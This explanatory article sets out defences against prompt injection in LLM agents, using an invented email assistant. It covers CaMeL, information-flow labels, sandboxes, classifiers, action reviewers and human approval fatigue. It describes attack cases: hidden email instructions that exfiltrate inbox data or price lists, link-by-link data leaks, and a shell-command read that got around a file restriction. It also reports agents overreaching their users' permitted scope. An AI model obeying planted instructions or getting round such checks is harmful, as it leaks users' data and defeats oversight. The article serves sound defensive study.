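Other figures measure researchers' activity. Microsoft says indirect injection is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI flaws that people report to it, but that depends on what researchers choose to examine and what Microsoft rewards. Microsoft's public contest, LLMail-Inject, drew more than 800 participants and produced over 370,000 prompts, which show how people attack an email assistant when invited to.

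Security companies could in principle produce better figures, because their products scan customers' traffic. But they sell more when the threat looks large, and their figures are easy to misread. Suppose a filter on the email assistant wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. It will flag about 1,000 harmless messages a year, ten times the number of real attacks, and the vendor could report them all as attacks blocked. To calculate a detection rate for live traffic, the vendor would have to know how many attacks its product missed. In practice, a rate such as 99% is usually measured on attacks the vendor assembled, so all the doubts about fixed test sets apply to it.

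The company can't easily measure how often attacks occur. At one attack per 100,000 messages, staff would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could search for suspicious messages instead, but they would mainly find the kinds of attack they already knew to look for.

### Why public incidents are a biased sample

Many victims never notice an attack. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that Claude had broken into, the two it reached had not detected anything, although the earliest incident dated from April. Theft through an assistant can be even harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration in which a hidden instruction in an email got ChatGPT's research agent to send data from the user's inbox to an outside address. The request came from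 the provider's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have recorded nothing. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in their controlled tests.

Incidents also become public only if someone looks for them and is willing to publish. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its tests, yet it began its review only after OpenAI's announcement. A business that keeps few logs couldn't carry out such a review. Microsoft publishes notices about flaws it has already fixed on its own servers for transparency, even though customers don't need to do anything. Another supplier could make the same fixes without disclosing them.

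Demonstrations have the opposite bias. Researchers get more attention for breaking Copilot or Claude than for breaking an obscure product, and they rarely write about attacks that failed. Well-known products that researchers actively test may therefore look less safe than products nobody has examined.

The cases also can't show how often a given protection fails, because they leave out the attacks it stopped. Suppose 100 attacks reach the email assistant, its classifier stops 95, and a rule about recipients stops four of the other five. Only the attack that succeeds leads to a published investigation, which lists both the classifier and the rule as protections that failed, even though together they stopped the other 99.

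## How can an application limit what a deceived model can do?

Suppose the hidden paragraph in a stranger's email deceives the email assistant's model, which generates a request to send the price list to an outside address. Nothing has left the company yet, because application code still has to carry out the request. That code can block the email without detecting the attack. A designer can therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and decide which actions the application should make impossible even then.

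It is safe to assume that a model will sometimes be deceived. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model was compromised at least some of the time, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Bounded Agents* tests its own access rules by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as though the model had already been deceived, so the result depends mainly on the code around the model.

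### Three rules for the email assistant

David C recommends a rule from a conversation on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't search the company's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them after reading a stranger's email, though it can still summarise the email.

A supplier has a few more rights, such as knowing the delivery dates of its own orders. The assistant could answer a supplier's question about those dates if the application limited the file search to that supplier's orders and the send-mail tool to replies. If an employee asks for a summary of mail from 20 senders, a strict reading of the rule leaves the assistant with only the rights that all 20 share, and there are probably none. The rule also requires the application to know who wrote the text.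 The application has to verify the sender's address, and even then the email may quote or forward somebody else's text.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes such an agent collect the private data and send it out. The email assistant has all three, and removing any one of them stops this kind of theft. Willison usually recommends restricting outside communication, because that reduces the agent's usefulness least. But data can reach an attacker in many ways, including through a web request, an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks.

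Willison's warning is about stolen data. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete mail, or to tell a colleague to approve a payment, needs neither private files nor an outside address. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A.** The agent processes untrustworthy input.
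- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta applies the rule to an email bot much like the invented one. With B and C, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders. With A and C, it can read any mail but has no access to sensitive data. With A and B, it can read all the mail and the private data, but it can write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option probably suits the invented company best, because its staff want help with outside mail and the answers are in internal files.

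An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. With A and C, the assistant could send convincing phishing emails from the company's address without opening any internal files. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of injection, and leaves problems such as mistakes and excessive permissions to other controls.

### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build a useful agent within such limits. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Each pattern involves a trade-off.

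| Pattern | How the email assistant would work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands, such as "show the latest invoice", and never sees the results. | It can't summarise anything, and each new kind of request needs a new command. |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any mail, and the application allows no others. | It can't change course because of something it finds. |
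| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each email and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. | Most of the content, and any comparison that needs the full text of several emails. |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools. Another, with no tools, reads the mail and stores its answers in variables that the planner can pass on but not open. | The planner can't react to text it never sees. |
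| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which the application then runs on the mail. | The program has to anticipate every case in advance. |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer. | The answer can't reflect details of the request that the earlier step left out. |

Context minimisation guards against hostile users, while the other patterns mainly guard against hostile content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that planning first would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because what strangers write should rarely determine which actions it takes. The plan has to be flexible, because the number of emails to send can't always be fixed in advance, such as when an employee asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday.

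In another, harder sample request, the user asks the assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants. The planner can include a file search in the plan, but what to search for has to come from the sender's email.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a stricter version of the dual-LLM pattern. The model that reads untrusted text can return only pre-approved types of structured data, with no free text, which leaves little room to pass on a malicious instruction. According to Red Hat, this drastically reduces prompt injection in benchmarks. But developers have to design it separately for each application, and agents sometimes fail at tasks because converting the text to structured data removes context they need.

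### CaMeL, and one malicious email through it

In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, an attacker can still change the data that a plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, but the second model does, and a line planted in them can make it return the attacker's address as Bob's. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

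Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL to close it. CaMeL fixes the plan in advance and also tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a short program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified program for the invented assistant might look like this, after an employee asks it to answer the latest email from a supplier called Harlow with the delivery dates for its order:

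```
address = look_up_contact("Harlow")
email   = get_latest_email(sender=address)
order   = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
dates   = search_files("delivery dates " + order)
reply   = quarantined_model("Write a reply with the dates", email, dates)
send_email(to=address, body=reply)
```

Suppose a criminal has taken over Harlow's mailbox and sent an email asking about an order. In a hidden paragraph, the criminal tells the assistant to find next year's price list and send it to another address.

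1. The planner writes the program from the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. Nobody has opened the email yet, so the hidden paragraph can't add a line to the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches a tag to it, recording that the text came from outside and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
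3. The quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools, but the hidden paragraph deceives it, and it returns "next year's price list" in place of an order number. If the program had required eight digits, the attack would have ended here.
4. The interpreter gives `order` the same outside tag as the email, because one came from the other. The file search returns the price list, which has a tag saying that only staff may read it.
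5. The quarantined model writes a reply full of prices. The interpreter gives `reply` the tags of both the email and the price list.
6. Before sending, the interpreter checks the company's policy for `send_email`. Harlow is not allowed to read the price list, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee.

The program took the recipient's address from the contact list, so it sent nothing to the criminal's other address. For Bob's document, the tag would show that the address came from the meeting notes, and a policy could require that addresses come from a trusted source. If the employee had asked only for a summary of the morning's mail, the program would have contained no file search or send command, and the hidden paragraph could at worst have spoiled the summary.

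### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, banking and travel tools, with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers recorded two successful attacks in their own evaluation on this benchmark. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document instructed, a case the designers had excluded from their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching check counted that as a success for the attacker.

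Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 task attempts. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, and a few attacks succeeded.

The researchers also found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed tool calls or file reads that a program for the user's task would never contain. Planning before reading should defeat these attacks, about two-thirds of the total, without any policy. A high score on the whole set is therefore weaker evidence for the policies than it appears.

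The planning-first approach failed twice in that group. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attacker could then call any tool without changing the program.

### Labels and tool-call policies

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. As *SPA* (2026) explains, it covers two properties. Confidentiality is about how sensitive information is and who may receive it. Integrity is about how trustworthy it is and what it may influence. In the simplest version, every value has a secrecy level c and a trust level t, and a value computed from several others takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them:

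c = max(c₁, …, cₙ) and t = min(t₁, …, tₙ).

The application sends a value only to recipients whose clearance is at least the value's secrecy level, and lets it influence a sensitive action only if its trust level is high enough. Suppose a price list has secrecy 2 and trust 1, and a stranger's email has secrecy 0 and trust 0. Any text based on both gets the higher secrecy and the lower trust, which are 2 and 0. The assistant can show that text to an employee with clearance of at least 2, but it can't send it outside the organization or use it to choose which files to delete.

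FIDES, another research system, keeps one such label for everything its planner has read. Once the planner reads a stranger's email, whatever it does next counts as untrusted, which is close to the rule about dropping privileges. CaMeL labels values separately, which is less drastic because reading one hostile email doesn't taint the whole session.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which checks an agent's program before it runs. The agent writes its actions in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track what each piece of code can do. TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper. Code may compute with the contents, but the compiler rejects the program if that code could also write a file, contact the network or pass the contents back to the agent's model.

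With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. To summarise a secret file, TACIT needs a second model that the company trusts to read it. TACIT also doesn't stop leaks through timing, and its compiler can't check outside programs that the agent starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox for those programs.

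*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control everything the agent does, including its planning. The design keeps protected files in separate storage and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary of each one. To send a file, the agent proposes a complete request with the recipient, the channel and the reference number. A policy engine approves or rejects exactly that request, and the approval includes a code computed from all the request's details. A separate program, the only one that can reach the mail server, recomputes the code before it sends anything. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the codes no longer match and the email doesn't go out.

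SecureClaw thus needs two separate barriers. If the agent could contact the mail server directly, it could bypass the checks on its requests. If it held the full text of the files, it could pass secrets to another agent or leave them in shared memory without sending an email. In a benchmark of such leaks, an undefended agent leaked something in 94% of cases, compared with 3% for SecureClaw.

### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

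Developers can add simpler controls to an existing product without changing how its model plans. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison described in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. The model can still read planted instructions, which can distort its answers. OpenAI says the mode is for people at higher risk, because it removes some functions.

These limits are deterministic, but several have had gaps. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, a researcher, exploited the last rule by building a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet. Text on the site instructed Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links, and the server recorded each step. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then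 stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

PromptArmor found a different problem in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could send data only to approved domains, but one of those was Anthropic's API. A planted instruction could include the attacker's API key and have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Restricting an agent to approved domains is therefore a weak limit if anyone can open an account on one of them.

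A sandbox can restrict which files and networks a program can reach, whichever tool the model uses. When PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the model couldn't open a file of passwords with Antigravity's file-reading tool, so it read the file with a shell command, which the restriction didn't cover. A sandbox that excluded the file would have blocked both routes.

### Where the guarantees stop

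All these designs guarantee only what someone has written into a policy. If the company labels the price list as public by mistake, CaMeL will let the assistant send it to anyone. Willison worries that people have to write and maintain these policies, and that users who see too many approval requests will start approving everything. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL's policies are local, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole run, such as "every customer eventually gets an answer".

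The tracking can have errors too. Garby and colleagues describe a leak that CaMeL misses because it tags a variable only when a line that changes it actually runs. In outline:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

When the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret tag. The next line then leaves `rich` true and untagged. The email goes out, and the outsider can infer from its arrival that the balance is high. An attacker would have to get the planner to write such a program, which is unlikely while the planner receives only an honest employee's request. Garby and colleagues built their own system, whose interpreter has a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of error.

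A more practical gap appears when agents call other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents with CaMeL but set no data policies. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator correctly handled the records as data, but then put the summary into its request to the third, a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

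Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent individually, and 0.0% with the two channels.

False content inside a permitted message is the hardest problem, because no rule about sources and recipients can detect it. The employee wants the assistant to answer Harlow, and Harlow is allowed to know the delivery dates. If the hidden paragraph gets the quarantined model to add that the company accepts a 10% price rise, the reply still contains no secret and goes to the right address. A fixed template with a space for the dates would prevent this, but the assistant could then answer only questions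 that someone had planned for.

The system built by Garby and colleagues had the same limit. In 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had used a command that marks untrusted data as trusted. Removing that command blocked the attack but also made some legitimate tasks impossible, because genuine and forged payment instructions in a file carry the same label.

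### How much usefulness do these designs cost?

Critics object that an agent which can't act on what it reads is hardly an agent, and some of the figures support them. Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with three other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 198 of 629 | 68 of 97 |
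| Faramesh | 144 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| IPIGuard | 96 of 629 | 63 of 97 |
| DRIFT | 15 of 629 | 58 of 97 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

All four defences caused some ordinary tasks to fail. SecureClaw caused nine to fail and stopped nearly every attack, but Ma and Schmid designed it, so they had more reason to tune it than the others. CaMeL caused a much heavier loss of tasks in the rerun by Garby and colleagues. TypeGuard's designers tested their system on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. It completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. They observed that many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow.

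Other results are much better. On simulated customer-service tasks, agents using TACIT did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them correct mistakes. On a set of programming problems, the share solved fell only from 43.3% to 41.7%. These tests show that having agents write programs in a restricted language barely reduces their performance. They provide less evidence about the effect of strict data policies, which cause most of the loss in Garby and colleagues' rerun of CaMeL.

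CaMeL also reduces task completion less when the models are better. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without data policies lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool. A company would need to do this once for each tool it uses.

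The objection also grows stronger as models improve. In the same researchers' multi-agent test, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the design made the agent less useful with no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have worked. Their caution is reasonable, because the stronger version of Shade raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding from under 1% to over 90%. A limit in application code doesn't weaken as attacks become more persuasive.

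At the invented company, how much these restrictions would interfere with work depends on what staff ask for. If they mostly want summaries and replies to known contacts, planning first and restricting recipients would interfere with few requests. When a request requires the assistant to follow a stranger's instructions or send internal files to a new address, the company could let it prepare only a draft. Before enforcing the policies, the company could also count how many of the past month's requests they would have blocked.

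## What do filters, automated reviewers and human approval add?

If a deceived model sends Harlow an email accepting a 10% price rise on the company's behalf, no rule about sources or recipients will stop it. Catching it requires judging what the text means. Classifiers, reviewing models and people can all do that, but they miss some attacks and raise some false alarms.

### Where each check sits

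| Check | When it runs | What it has to go on | A typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Before fetched text reaches the model | The email, file or web page | An instruction worded like ordinary business |
| Output classifier | Before the model's answer reaches anyone | The answer, sometimes with the request | Harmful text in an unfamiliar form |
| Action reviewer, usually another model | Before the application runs a tool call | The employee's request and the proposed call | An action that fits the words of the request but not what the employee meant |
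| Human approver | At the same point | Whatever the approval prompt shows | An action that looks routine on the screen |

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an input classifier and an action reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier adds a warning before the agent reads suspicious text, instead of blocking the text. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the tools' results so that planted text doesn't reach the reviewer.

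In the email assistant, such a reviewer would receive the request to summarise the morning's mail and a tool call that sends the price list to an outside address. It could notice the mismatch without reading the hidden paragraph. However, it can't check where details came from. If an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

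### 95 real alarms and 100,000 false ones

Suppose the company installs an input classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. With 100 attacks among 10 million messages, a year's alarms are:

- real: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If an employee spent a minute on each, reviewing them would take nearly 1,700 hours a year, most of a full-time job. If the application blocked every flagged message instead, the company would lose about 270 legitimate messages a day.

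In general, if a share π of messages are attacks, and the classifier catches a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the catch rate d. Catching every attack would add only five real alarms a year. For half of all alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about one harmless message in 105,000.

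The numbers change if the company checks only consequential actions, such as sending an internal file outside the company. If one message in 200 leads to such an action, there would be 50,000 a year, and a reviewer with the same error rates would raise about 500 false alarms, or ten a week. The reviewer would also have fewer attacks to find, because an attack that fails against the model produces no action. If four of the 100 attacks succeed, as they would at Opus 5's browser rate, the reviewer would stop 3.8 of them on average. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, but at about ten alarms a week, a person could read them all.

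OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly runs in a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three.

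A classifier's error rates can change when it checks a different kind of text. *Parallax* (2026) used a classifier trained on injected text to check an agent's actions, such as writing a file or sending an email. It reports that when the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, and the classifier was responsible for 14 of those blocks, all at full confidence. When the system sent the most error-prone types of action to a different check, it blocked none of the 50, although that result is compatible with a true rate of wrongful blocks of almost 6%.

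### Long inputs hide harmful text

An attacker may be able to weaken a classifier just by adding harmless text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails (models that classify text as safe or unsafe), counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. They surrounded harmful and harmless samples from public test sets with harmless Wikipedia text, making inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. On average, the guardrails caught 73% of the harmful samples at the shortest length, 44% at 4,000 words and 23% at the longest.

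The guardrails differed greatly in how well they handled longer inputs. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to 0.1%, partly because about 40% of its outputs on the longest inputs were unreadable. A buyer who compared the two only on short text would have picked the worse one for long documents.

To find the cause, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful sample. Detection then fell by only 18 percentage points, compared with about 50 in the main test. The main cause is therefore dilution, meaning that the harmful part makes up a smaller share of the text. In the six guardrails whose internals the researchers examined, attention to the harmful part fell three- to fivefold.

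One remedy is to cut the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and raise an alarm if the guardrail flags any piece. With a version that chose the piece size by input length, the six guardrails detected an average of 81% of harmful requests buried in harmless text, up from 65%. Splitting the input requires more computing, and every piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of pieces, independently, a harmless document of 64 pieces has a 47% chance of raising an alarm (1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47).

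Chen and colleagues tested guardrails on harmful content, not planted instructions. A polite request to forward a price list contains nothing harmful, so these guardrails might miss it even in a short email. Dilution may also affect classifiers built to find injections, but the study doesn't establish that. As an easy precaution, the company can still scan each email separately before the application combines the morning's mail into one input.

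### Checking the request and the answer

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) tests a combined defence on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The input layer puts markers around the user's message, tells the model to treat the message as data, and adds a reminder to refuse harmful requests. The output layer then shows the same model its own answer in a fresh context and asks whether that answer is harmful. If the model outputs yes, the user gets a refusal.

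The researchers first tried one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful goals. They then let another model, Mistral-7B, try each goal up to ten times, revising its prompt after every failure. The table gives the percentage of goals the attacker achieved. False refusals are the percentage of 250 safe prompts that the model refused.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Qwen, false refusals | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts | Llama, false refusals |
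|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| Reminder only | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Markers only | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| Input and output layers | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

The combined defence was the strongest on both models, although its lead over the reminder on Llama could be due to chance. It also roughly doubled false refusals on Qwen and tripled them on Llama. Ordinary users would see fewer false refusals, because the test's safe prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones.

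On Qwen with fixed prompts, the input layer alone left an attack success rate of 18.3%, and adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. A company with a similar model might do better with the output check alone, though the researchers didn't test that setup against the adaptive attacker. The company would also have to measure the result on its own model, because a model that judges its own answers may miss the same problems it missed when writing them.

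A classifier's misses do more damage when it can switch off another protection. To spare ordinary users, an earlier version of the defence applied the input layer only to requests that a classifier had flagged. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those produced 73% of all the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues therefore removed the classifier.

### Models that review actions

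Anthropic's action reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure for both stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

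In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to having the project's history overwritten.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code deliberately vague maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files without being told whose. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. The automated reviewers approved 54% of these in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions.

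These results look much worse than Anthropic's, but 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that no reviewer could have known, because it appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. Stronger reviewer models didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 when the researchers switched its reviewer to Opus 5.5, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to give a decision whenever the review reached its second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

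The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, such as only the user's own files in one project. On those 132 actions, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents ran the whole tasks again with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy employee's instructions often won't be. The tests also didn't include attacks on the agents. Still, "reply only to Harlow, and only with the delivery dates for its own orders" gives a reviewer much more information than "answer Harlow".

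Codex's reviewer made another kind of error when it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated medium-risk and poorly authorised. It did so mostly because the harm seemed small or reversible. A company that wants to block every poorly authorised action can enforce that rule in code after the reviewer gives its ratings.

### The reviewer that blocked the clean-up

In August 2026 wunderwuzzi attacked Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack led the agent through ordinary-looking steps that ended with malicious code running on the machine, and the automated reviewer let the process start. In a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the process, but the reviewer blocked that command.

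The reviewer probably blocked the command because killing a process looks destructive. In the design that Anthropic described in March, the reviewer also doesn't receive tool results, so it would have lacked the evidence Claude had reacted to. Willison first called the case a prompt injection, but accepted a reader's correction on 30 August. Claude had never followed instructions from the attacker's site. The attacker had arranged the files so that harmless-looking code also ran the malicious part, which a scan for planted instructions can easily miss.

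According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a best-effort classifier and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network traffic controls. wunderwuzzi likewise recommends running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach. The case also suggests that a company should be able to stop an agent, and everything it has started, without the reviewer's permission.

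### People miss things too

In March Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rates don't prove that users were careless. A better measure of their care is how many dangerous commands they approve.

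Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. None of their own files were at stake, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent evidence on prompt injection.

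People seem to review more carefully when the decision is meaningful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to run a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that failures of user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of those 105, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

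Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better prompts help. In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. A prompt asking permission to send report.csv to the auditor looks fine. The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, with four kinds of prompt:

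| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

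More information clearly helped. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Real approvers would probably do worse than these volunteers, because they would almost never see an unsafe request and would have less reason to stay alert.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Their answers depended heavily on the action. They approved 88% of requests to phone the airport about a flight, but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling.

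For a different group, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven to the person, who approved 46% of them, so even perfect detection didn't guarantee a block. A further group wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of overreach. Yan recruited part of this group separately, which makes the comparison less reliable, but "ask" didn't work as a safe default.

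Sending people more requests can therefore make an application less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that safety is highest when the reviewer gets only some of the requests. The paper didn't test this on people, but the result fits the decline that Anthropic measured. Companies can look for fatigue in their own records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for changes in how often people overrule the agent. It also recommends rotating people between tasks.

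### When these checks are worth their cost

If the company can write an exact rule, ordinary code should enforce it. Reviewers are most useful for questions that no rule can settle, such as whether a reply to Harlow commits the company to a new price. They are also more useful when an action can't be undone. An employee can move a wrongly filed email back to the inbox, but can't recall a price list that has reached a competitor. Despite the results of its own study, Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

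Staff would need about 460 hours a year to review all 50,000 of the email assistant's consequential actions at 33 seconds each, and they would be tired for most of that time. If a model reviewed the actions first and staff looked only at the 500 or so it flagged, they would need less than five hours.

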